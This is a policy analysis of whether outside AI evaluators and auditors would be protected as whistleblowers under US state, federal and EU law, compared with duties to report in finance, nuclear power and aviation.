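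The main reply to the worry about access is to make access compulsory, because a developer that must host evaluators can't threaten to send them all away. Amodei has called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. Regulators in other industries already place staff inside companies without needing an invitation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff permanently inside the largest banks.

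Even then, a developer could dispute whether a document was necessary for the assessment, or take weeks to approve a request. Its employees might censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't see. The GovAI paper describes this as a risk even without a duty to report. Staff would probably be more careful still if they knew that evaluators had to report any suspected breach.

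The analogy with inspectors is also imperfect because inspectors work for the government and METR doesn't. If the developer could still choose its evaluators, a duty to report would give it a reason to pick those who seemed least likely to notice anything. Compulsory access would need something like the assignment system in Anthropic's framework to prevent this.

If lawmakers imposed a duty to report on embedded evaluators today, it would apply to a handful of organisations, and a developer could escape it by ending the arrangement. The duty would put evaluators' access at much less risk if lawmakers first required developers to host evaluators assigned by someone else.

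## Whistleblower protection in AI law: who is covered and who is not

An evaluator whose contract forbids her to contact a regulator needs a law that overrides the contract. Whistleblower protection can do that by shielding people who choose to report from dismissal, lawsuits and other retaliation. California, Illinois and the EU have such rules for people who report breaches of AI law, and the US Congress is considering a bill. But the California and Illinois laws were written for developers' own employees.

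One reason is that the best-known complaints came from employees. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about its agreements, and his office lists that letter as background to the federal bill he later introduced.

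### California's "covered employees"

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", which it defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, she may report information if she has reasonable cause to believe that it shows one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, which California defines as Illinois does;
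- the developer has violated the state's frontier AI rules, for example by skipping a test that its own published framework promised.

A covered employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists and the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must send their incident reports to that office.

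The protection is strong for the people it covers. A developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting, or punish her for reporting. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from reporting. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the reporter every month.

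One could just about argue that an outside evaluator is a covered employee, but the bill's history makes the argument hard to win. The argument is that the definition doesn't specify whose employee she must be, and someone METR pays to test Anthropic's monitoring is surely an employee responsible for assessing these risks.

In July 2025 the draft of SB 53 explicitly covered outsiders. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a provision on organisations that supply a developer with services for assessing or managing catastrophic risk. No contract, including an evaluator's confidentiality clause, could have prevented these organisations or their staff from reporting such a risk or a breach to the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer. At least as the committee summarised it, the provision didn't ban retaliation, so a developer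 could still have hired someone else the next time.

The July draft would also have required developers to publish any limits they placed on an outside assessor's freedom to talk to the public or government officials. The final law only requires large developers to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

California legislators amended SB 53 on 5 September to remove contractors from its whistleblower protections. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) gives no reason for the change, which it lists alongside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030. Protection for the developer's own staff also narrowed, from all employees in the July draft to covered employees in the final law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the amendments had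 gone into print so late that some advocates might not have updated their positions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reported that late changes had narrowed eligibility.

Three business groups had objected to the whistleblower rules as a whole. They argued that California already protected employees who report illegal acts, and that people would disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". The argument about existing protection is fair for an employee who reports a breach of SB 53, since the general law covers breaches of any statute. It doesn't justify removing contractors, because the general law also covers only employees.

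That general law might still help an evaluator a little. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a violation of the law, and it doesn't seem to require that the employer committed the violation. It might stop METR, based in Berkeley, from firing an employee who reported Anthropic to the attorney general. It wouldn't stop Anthropic from suing her or ending METR's access. An evaluator can also use the state's public channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but it comes with no protection against retaliation.

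### Illinois and New York

Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee almost word for word, along with the two matters she may report. The Illinois General Assembly added the state's emergency management agency, whose counterpart is oddly missing from California's law, to the list of recipients. But the Illinois Act gives nobody a right to sue over violations, and its list of conduct that can lead to a civil penalty doesn't include retaliation. A covered employee who loses her job would apparently have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. Another careless piece of drafting is the exemption that keeps employees' reports out of public records, which refers to reports made under Section 30 although the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

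None of this covers the outside auditors whom Illinois will require, since they aren't the developer's employees.

New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protection of its own. People who report breaches of it must rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is unusually broad. It covers former employees and individual independent contractors, so a freelance evaluator hired directly by a developer could be protected. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the danger breaks no law, which is why Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception among the states. But section 740 concerns the activities of the reporter's own employer, so someone who works for an evaluation organisation and reports a developer is probably not covered.

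### The EU Whistleblower Directive

EU law gives outsiders much more protection. The Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937), which member states must write into national law, predates the AI Act, but Article 87 of the Act applies it to reports of infringements of the Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the main obligations for developers of general-purpose models. During that year, anyone who reported a breach was protected only if it also fell into an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

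The Directive protects people who learn of a breach in a "work-related context". It covers:

- employees, former employees and people who learn of a breach while being recruited;
- self-employed people;
- shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, whether or not anyone pays them;
- people who work under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier.

A freelance evaluator is self-employed. An employee of METR probably works for a contractor, although the term doesn't fit well because METR takes no payment. This may not matter, because the Directive also covers information about breaches in another organisation with which the reporter is in contact through her work, which describes an embedded evaluator's situation almost exactly.

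The Directive's definition of retaliation also covers harms that outside experts can face, such as blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract for services. The Directive also protects the organisation that a reporter works for, so a developer may not punish METR because one of its employees went to the authorities. If a reporter suffers harm after her report, whoever caused it must prove that they acted for another reason.

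To qualify for protection under the Directive, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, and her motives don't matter. Suppose an external evaluator learns that a cybersecurity evaluation described in a developer's Model Report never took place. She can report this without first settling whether it infringes the AI Act or only the voluntary code, because the Directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach. The Directive does not cover dangers that neither break a rule nor defeat a rule's purpose, but California's protection covers some of them.

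She also has a choice of recipients. The Directive encourages people to report inside the organisation first if that is likely to work and they don't risk retaliation, but it lets them go straight to an authority. A report to an EU institution such as the Commission counts as well. Going public is harder. She keeps her protection only in certain cases:

- She has already reported to an authority, and it hasn't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
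- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to one would lead to retaliation.

Relief from liability is probably the most valuable part for an evaluator. Someone who reports under these rules doesn't breach any restriction on disclosure, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. A contract can't waive this right. The confidentiality clause that would stop her from reporting in California therefore wouldn't stop her from writing to the AI Office, though it would still cover secrets unrelated to the breach.

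The AI Office has had a dedicated whistleblower channel since November 2025. It is meant for people with a professional connection to a developer, unlike the complaints tool, which anyone can use. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous, and an encrypted inbox lets the Office ask further questions without learning who they are. Anonymity protects an outside evaluator less than an employee. A developer with thousands of staff may never find out which of them made a report, but it would have few people to suspect if the report relied on a document that only two visiting evaluators had seen.

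Geography also limits the Directive's protection, because member states enforce it through their own courts. The embedded assessments of 2026 examined American companies, and American organisations carried out most of them. A court in Germany or France could probably do little for a Californian evaluator whose Californian host ended her access.

Independent researchers are the hardest case because it is unclear whether they meet the Directive's requirement of a work-related context, defined as work activities through which people learn of breaches and within which they could suffer retaliation. The work need not be paid, since volunteers can qualify. A university researcher who tests a public chatbot as part of her job is working, but it is a stretch to call her "in contact" with its developer. Her case would be stronger if she had joined the developer's researcher access programme. A hobbyist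 who has no work connection with the company is almost certainly not covered. Neither is likely to have signed a confidentiality agreement, so they need the Directive's relief less than an evaluator does, but a developer could still close their accounts or threaten to sue them over its terms of use.

A member of the scientific panel who privately reports something she found in her university lab would be in much the same position as the university researcher, because her seat on the panel gives her a work relationship with the Commission, not with the developer.

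### The federal bill

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. The Senate sent it to a committee the same day, and a year later the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed that as the last action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of early December there was no public sign that either version had become law.

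The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The danger wouldn't have to meet California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Reports could go to managers, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it hadn't decided within 180 days, go to a federal court. She could get her job back with double back pay and damages, and no contract could waive these rights.

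A freelancer hired by a developer to test its model would therefore be well protected, but an employee of an evaluation organisation would not, because the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the person for the work. METR, for example, pays its own staff and took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment. The bill would stop METR from punishing an employee who reported Anthropic, but it wouldn't apply to Anthropic.

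Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, reach the same conclusion. The paper comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, and a think tank called the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. It supports the bill but warns that evaluators could see a developer reporting results selectively, or arranging a test so that it understates what a model can do, and have no protection if they reported it. Three of the authors then urged Congress in August, in the article that also recounts Kokotajlo's case, to widen the bill before passing it. The July paper's proposals that matter most to outsiders are:

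- covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or related safety information, under a written agreement, including organisations;
- extending the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence that person's work through a written contract, whether or not it pays her;
- letting such people go directly to a federal court if a complaint to the Labor Department doesn't suit their case;
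- covering breaches of state AI laws, without which a report about SB 53 would be protected only if it also revealed a serious danger;
- banning agreements that discourage reporting, since someone who doesn't know that her confidentiality clause is unenforceable may obey it;
- presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

Gitau and colleagues cite precedents in which Congress and the courts extended protection beyond an organisation's direct employees. These include a law that protects the staff of federal contractors and a Supreme Court ruling that extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a finance law, to contractors' employees. But these precedents mainly stop a contractor from punishing its own staff, which the bill already does. Stopping the client from punishing a contractor's staff would be a bigger step.

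The bill's remedies would also need changing. Double back pay would give nothing to an evaluator whom the developer never paid. An order restoring her access might help more, but a three-week engagement would be over long before a court ruled. The 90-day presumption would help most when a developer suddenly ends an assessment, but would do little if the developer waited six months and then chose a different evaluator.

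Developers might respond to wider coverage by giving fewer outsiders access to their models. The proposals above shouldn't worry them much, because the protected reports would go to officials or to the company itself. Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who go public after other channels fail, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Developers are more likely to resist that protection for outside evaluators, who may test a competitor's model the following month. Congress could leave public disclosure by evaluators unprotected and still close most of the gap in coverage.

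Even the widened bill would not cover independent researchers, because someone who studies a public model has no written agreement giving her access to a non-public one.

| Would the law protect her from the developer? | Freelancer hired by the developer | Employee of an evaluation organisation | Academic testing a public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Very unlikely | No |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No | Very unlikely | No |
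| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Probably | Probably not | No |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Federal bill as introduced | Yes | No | No |
| Federal bill as Gitau and colleagues would amend it | Yes | Yes | No |

More people will soon be in the middle column. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Protecting those auditors isn't a top priority for most advocates. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition that wrote to Senate leaders. The coalition's minimum demands included mandatory independent audits, but it mentioned whistleblower protection only among several other measures that deserve attention. If Congress followed that order, it could create a profession of auditors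 before giving any of them whistleblower protection.

### A duty without protection

Suppose California left SB 53 as it is but required evaluators to report any suspected breach to the Office of Emergency Services within ten days. An evaluator notices that a promised safety test is missing from a log. The state can fine her if she stays silent, but if she reports it, the developer can end her engagement and sue her for breaking her confidentiality clause. She would have a good defence, because courts are reluctant to enforce a contract against someone who did what a statute required. But she would have to pay a lawyer to make that argument, and winning wouldn't restore her access. Without the duty, she could avoid both the fine and the lawsuit by staying silent.

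Adding evaluators to the definition of a covered employee wouldn't be enough. SB 53 protects people who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the rules, and this evaluator has only a suspicion. She would also have to report it to an office that isn't on the list of protected recipients. To protect her, lawmakers would have to cover every report that the duty requires, whatever level of certainty it sets and whichever office it names.

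## Whistleblower protection in finance, nuclear power and aviation

An employee of an evaluation organisation who reports a developer can suffer retaliation from both the developer and her own employer. American law has dealt for decades with similar cases, such as an accountant who discovers fraud at a client or an engineer who works for a subcontractor at an unsafe nuclear site. Three federal statutes protect such people, but mainly against their own employers.

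### Three statutes

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had defrauded its shareholders with its accountants' help. Section 806 bars public companies and their contractors from punishing an employee who reports such fraud. Congress modelled it on the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21), passed in 2000. The nuclear industry's whistleblower rule, section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, dates from 1978.

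| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Energy Reorganization Act, section 211 | AIR21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose employees it covers | Public companies, their contractors and subcontractors | Nuclear licence holders and applicants, their contractors and subcontractors, Energy Department contractors and two federal agencies | Airlines and, since 2020, aircraft manufacturers, with their contractors and subcontractors |
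| Recipient | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | The employer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress, or a federal or state proceeding | The employer or federal authorities |
| Remedy | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal costs | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
| Time limit for complaining | 180 days | 180 days | 90 days |

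In all three industries, the whistleblower complains to the Labor Department. If her report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. SB 53 sets the same test for covered employees. If the department hasn't reached a final decision, a whistleblower can go to federal court after 180 days in finance and after a year in nuclear power.

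The time limits run from the date of the retaliation, not the date of the report. If an airline's repair contractor fires a mechanic on 1 March, he has until 30 May to complain. An accountant fired on the same day has until 28 August. The mechanic could easily miss his deadline if he looks for a new job before calling a lawyer.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also punish retaliation itself, by fining an operator or contractor or by suspending the operator's licence. Its rules forbid agreements that discourage employees from contacting it. The penalties give companies a reason not to retaliate even if the whistleblower can't afford a lawsuit, though a fine doesn't get her job back.

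The case of Walter Tamosaitis shows how a client's pressure can affect a contractor's employee. Tamosaitis was an engineer at URS, a subcontractor to Bechtel at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state. In 2010 he raised safety concerns about a plant for treating radioactive waste, and URS removed him from the project. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that his section 211 claim against URS could go to trial. There was evidence that Bechtel had encouraged his removal because of his complaints, and that URS had knowingly gone along with it.

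### Lawson v. FMR

The US Supreme Court decided in 2014 that Sarbanes-Oxley protects the employees of a public company's contractors as well as the company's own. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies in the FMR group, which managed the Fidelity mutual funds. Lawson, a senior director of finance, alleged that FMR forced her out after she questioned accounting methods that she believed overstated the funds' expenses. Zang, a portfolio manager, alleged that FMR fired him for raising concerns about inaccuracies in a draft filing for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

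FMR argued that even if all this was true, the Act protected only employees of public companies. The funds were public companies, but like most mutual funds they had no employees, so on FMR's reading nobody who ran them could have been a protected whistleblower. An appeals court agreed with FMR, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*. The ruling allowed the two claims to proceed but didn't settle whether FMR had retaliated.

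Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2014), writing for the majority in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, began with the wording of the Act. The Act bars a contractor from discharging "an employee", which ordinarily means the contractor's own employee. The remedies support this reading, because a contractor can't give someone back a job at another company.

Ginsburg also relied on what had happened at Enron, where two outside firms punished whistleblowers on their own staff after Enron complained. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen took a partner off the Enron team after Enron objected to his questions about its accounting. The brokerage UBS PaineWebber fired a broker within hours of Enron's complaint about his advice to sell its shares.

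Her last main argument bears directly on a duty to report. Sarbanes-Oxley requires accountants and lawyers who work for public companies to investigate and report certain misconduct, or risk a ban from practising before the SEC. Only Section 806 of the Act protects them from their employers' retaliation for doing so. The majority refused to believe that Congress meant to let them be dismissed "for complying with the law".

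Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues dissented, worried that the majority's reading would also cover the babysitter of someone who works for a public company. The majority admitted that the wording has this odd result, but thought few babysitters would discover shareholder fraud. The Labor Department had already protected contractors' employees for almost a decade, and nobody could name a case in which such an employee had brought a claim unrelated to shareholder fraud. The majority didn't set an outer limit, though the government suggested protecting contractors' employees only when their reports concern the contractor's work for the public company.

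The ruling gives evaluators little protection against a developer that responds to a report by choosing a different evaluator. Lawson and Zang had sued their own employers, so the Court didn't need to decide whether a client can be liable, and its emphasis on the employment relationship doesn't support the argument that a client can be.

Protecting experts from their own employer still helps when a client puts pressure on that employer, as Enron did. If the firm can't legally give in, the client has to drop the whole firm to get rid of one person. Dropping the firm is awkward during a compulsory audit but easy during a voluntary three-week assessment.

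An AI law that copied the Sarbanes-Oxley list of recipients might also leave a gap. The list covers internal reports to a supervisor or to someone else "working for the employer" who can investigate. An embedded evaluator would usually tell the developer first, but the developer isn't her employer. Ginsburg thought it implausible that Congress meant to leave an FMR employee without a remedy for warning the funds' directors, but listing the developer explicitly in an AI law would be safer.

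### The SEC's awards

Whistleblowers in finance can also receive a reward under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, and if several whistleblowers helped, they share it. Awards come from a fund financed by penalties for breaking securities law.

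The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) states that the agency had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2011. Awards fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. They partly recovered in the year to September 2026, when the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak (2026) in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The total since 2011 is therefore above $2.4 billion, for roughly 550 awards.

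Most people who send tips to the SEC receive no award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips that year and 48 people who received awards. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips, which suggests how much sorting an AI regulator with a few dozen staff would have to do if it offered money.

People outside a company can also win SEC awards for reporting it, and they made up about 38% of recipients in fiscal 2024. The SEC's examples include investors, competitors and market observers. Outsiders may use public information if their analysis reveals something that isn't generally known. Under a similar AI programme, an independent researcher could earn an award by showing from public documents that a developer had broken its own safety framework.

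The SEC also acts against companies that try to stop people from contacting it, and brought 11 such cases in fiscal 2024. In the largest, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over settlement agreements that impeded hundreds of clients from reporting possible violations. An AI regulator with this power could challenge an evaluator's confidentiality clause before anyone had to risk breaking it.

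Awards on the SEC's terms would achieve little under current state AI laws because the penalties are too small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation could not exceed the SEC's $1 million threshold. Illinois allows up to $3 million for later violations, and a whistleblower's award from that maximum would be $300,000 to $900,000. That is well below the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI, though it would be a large sum for someone at a small non-profit.

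### Why external auditors usually can't collect

The SEC's rules generally exclude external auditors from awards. The exclusion covers information that someone at an accounting firm gets through an audit required by securities law, if it concerns a violation by the client. There are three main exceptions:

- The auditor reasonably believes that she must report to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
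- She reasonably believes that the company is doing something that will impede an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since she told the client's audit committee, its chief legal or compliance officer, or her own supervisor. If they seemed to know already, the 120 days start when she got the information.

Even under these exceptions, she can't collect an award if her submission would conflict with section 10A, which requires auditors to respond to illegal acts they discover. The exclusion applies only to the award, so she is still protected from retaliation.

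The exclusion is meant to keep people who already have to report from being paid to wait. Suppose an auditor finds $2 million of invented revenue in a client's accounts. If she could collect 30% of the eventual penalty, she might earn more by keeping quiet until the fraud reached $20 million. More generally, the SEC doesn't count a report as voluntary if the person already had a legal duty to make it to the SEC. It can also cut awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025.

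The 120-day exception lets some auditors collect an award after waiting, but only if they first raised the problem with someone who could deal with it, or had reason to think that person already knew. If that person does nothing for four months, the SEC would rather pay the auditor than not hear about the fraud.

If lawmakers required AI evaluators to report violations, they would have the same reason to exclude them from awards. They might want to exclude hired auditors even without such a duty. Illinois forbids auditors' fees that depend on the result of the audit, and an award of 30% of the developer's fine would be close to such a fee. Neither problem applies to an independent researcher who has no client and no duty to report, so awards would suit her much better.

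### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how whistleblowers behaved and what happened to them. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields. Where the evidence was unclear, they gave a range.

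| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had at least a partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Harmed their career by reporting | 43–57% |
| Helped their career by reporting | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the 30 whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% ended up telling someone outside it. Of the four who sought anonymity, two later lost it. Only four reported through a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for financial motives doesn't show that payments wouldn't encourage people to report.

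Only two of the 30, Harry Markopolos and Erin Brockovich, were definitely outsiders. Markopolos reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Brockovich took on the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. It is unclear whether the source of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, was an insider. Neither Madoff nor the utility had hired the outsider who exposed them, so the sample contains no clear counterpart to an AI auditor or evaluator.

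The sample also can't show how common outsiders are among whistleblowers in general. Beri and Baker consider their figure of at least 90% insiders compatible with the SEC's 62%, but the difference is large. Lists of famous whistleblowers may over-represent employees who defied their bosses, compared with analysts who noticed something odd in a company's accounts.

The researchers acknowledge that they studied only famous cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded. The sample excludes people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, as well as those whose reports failed. The study therefore can't show whether protection or money makes anyone more likely to report. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a dismissal makes a better news story, or too low, because some people may have given up after an early threat. Anonymous whistleblowers are probably underrepresented, because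 anonymity makes it harder to become famous.

Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what they could about colleagues who stayed silent, but that information was too sparse to publish. Their case for awards relies more on economic theory, a review of experiments which found money makes people more likely to report, and the SEC's record. They concede that the experiments conflict on whether money can weaken moral motives.

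The paper makes ten recommendations for an office that would receive and investigate reports about AI companies. The main ones are:

- paying whistleblowers a large share of the penalty, possibly more than the SEC's 30%, and making penalties large enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law;
- banning retaliation by employers, and offering witness protection to people who face threats of violence;
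- accepting anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, with good cybersecurity;
- hiring enough staff to sort through the reports;
- publicising the office, and possibly advising people on whether they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

The advice would be especially useful to an evaluator who found a gap in a log and didn't know whether it was a breach. Offering it doesn't require a new right to sue or a large fine. But her confidentiality clause might not permit her to show the adviser what she had found.

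Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may need smaller awards because they already have reasons to find and report wrongdoing. They also warn that developers might cite a very generous programme as a reason to resist audits, including voluntary ones. They therefore suggest that introducing such a programme gradually may be better.

### A protected choice and a duty

Whistleblower protection lets a person with information choose whether to report it, and an award gives her another reason to do so. A duty requires her to report. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer skipped a promised safety test, and her manager asks her to drop the matter because their organisation depends on that developer for most of its work.

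An expert with the kind of protection that Sarbanes-Oxley gives can go to the regulator. If her employer fires her for it, she has 180 days to complain, and a year or two later she might win back a job among people who no longer want her there. Her colleagues would know that she had chosen to put their work at risk. Social pressure of this kind was a deterrent for 47–77% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample.

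If she has a duty to report, her manager is asking her to break the law, and she can tell him so. The developer would also have known from the start that any evaluator who found the missing test would have to report it, which would make it harder to see her as disloyal. But without protection from retaliation, she would be in much the same position as accountants and lawyers under FMR's reading of Sarbanes-Oxley.

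Protection also works only if an expert trusts it. Someone who expects to lose her career despite the statute will probably stay silent, and the retaliation in the 30 cases suggests that this fear is often reasonable. A duty to report could make even her speak up, but only if she thinks the authorities might find out what she knew. An auditor's working papers can show that she noticed a problem, but an evaluator who heard about the missing test over lunch may have left no record.

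## Financial auditors: a duty to report that has existed for decades

Accounting firms that audit American public companies have had a duty to report clients' illegal acts since 1996. This duty is the closest precedent for requiring a hired AI auditor or evaluator to report violations to the government, because the client pays the firm and shows it confidential records. But the firm must first give the client a chance to act, and the SEC receives fewer than ten of these reports a year.

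Congress created the duty in December 1995 by adding section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents public company auditors, traces the duty to a 1986 bill that responded to the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American mortgage lenders. The bill changed a great deal during almost ten years of debate.

### Section 10A, step by step

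The text in the U.S. Code works like this:

1. Every audit must include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the amounts in the accounts.
2. If the firm learns that an illegal act has or may have occurred, it must determine whether one is likely and how it would affect the accounts, including through fines. This applies even if the act seems immaterial.
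3. As soon as practicable, the firm must tell management and make sure that the audit committee, a group of independent directors, knows about the act. It can skip this only if the act is clearly inconsequential.
4. The firm must report to the whole board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that senior management and the board have failed to put it right in time, and that this failure will probably make the firm depart from its standard audit report or resign.
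5. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and must send the firm a copy of the notice.
6. If the firm doesn't receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send its report to the SEC. It may also resign, but it still has to send the report.

Suppose an auditor finds that a software company has recorded $40 million of sales to a customer that doesn't exist. She tells the finance director and the audit committee, but they do nothing. Her firm then reports the matter to the board on a Monday. The board has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC, and if it doesn't, the firm must do so by the end of Wednesday.

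The last two steps are quick and leave almost nothing to judgement, but the earlier ones have no fixed deadlines, and the audit firm decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred, whether it is material and whether the company has responded properly. If the software company had removed the fake sales before publishing its accounts, section 10A wouldn't have required anyone to tell the SEC about them, even if the fraud was deliberate.

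An illegal act means a violation of any law, not just accounting rules. An auditor who learns that a client paid a customs official a small bribe must tell the company. But she doesn't have to tell the SEC unless the bribe, or the penalty it might lead to, is large enough to matter to the accounts.

Section 10A also protects the firm from private lawsuits over "any finding, conclusion, or statement" in a report that it sends to the SEC under these rules. If the software company's customer turned out to be real, neither the company nor its shareholders could sue the firm for what it had told the SEC. The protection doesn't clearly extend to earlier warnings to management, and it doesn't cover a failure to report.

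The SEC can fine a firm that wilfully breaks the rules in the last two steps. This penalty doesn't apply to the earlier judgements, although the SEC can use its other powers against an auditor who makes those judgements badly.

### The European rule

The European Union's Audit Regulation (537/2014) covers the auditors of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Article 12 requires them to report promptly any information from the audit that may bring about:

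- a material breach of the laws that govern the company's authorisation or its particular line of business;
- a material threat to its continued functioning, or doubt about it;
- a refusal to give an audit opinion, or an adverse or qualified one.

The auditor can report without first telling the company or waiting to see what it does. Suppose she discovers that a bank has counted the same assets twice and may have less capital than its licence requires. She must write to the banking supervisor promptly, even if the bank's managers promise to raise the money within a month.

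The second trigger, a threat to the company's survival, applies even without a breach. A bank can obey every rule and still run out of cash, and its auditor has to report that danger. This works because accountants broadly agree on what counts as such a threat. AI evaluators don't yet agree as much on when a lawful model is dangerous enough to report.

Article 7 of the regulation is closer to the American approach. An auditor who suspects fraud or another irregularity must tell the company and invite it to investigate, and must inform the authorities if the company doesn't investigate. A company could apparently avoid being reported by carrying out a weak investigation, unless Article 12 also applied.

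Under both articles, a good-faith report to the authorities doesn't breach "any contractual or legal restriction on disclosure of information". The European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), which places a similar duty on auditors of investment firms, also rules out "liability of any kind" for a good-faith report. Article 12 lacks those words, so a client might still try to sue on other grounds, such as negligence.

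| | Section 10A | Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | Accounting firm that audits a public company | Auditor of a public-interest entity |
| Trigger | A likely, material illegal act that the company hasn't put right | Information that may lead to a material breach, a threat to the company's survival or anything but a clean opinion |
| Recipient | The board, then the SEC | The company's supervisor or, if the member state prefers, the auditor's |
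| Deadline | One business day for the board, then one for the firm | "Promptly" |
| Penalty | Fines, or suspension from practising before the SEC | Sanctions from national authorities |
| Protection | No private lawsuits over the report | No breach of confidentiality if the report is in good faith |

A separate EU rule, in the *Prudential Supervision* provisions, lets supervisors require a bank to replace an auditor who fails to report.

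### How often auditors report

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has counted section 10A reports twice. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) found six in roughly the first four years. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) found another 23 by 15 May 2003, for a total of 29.

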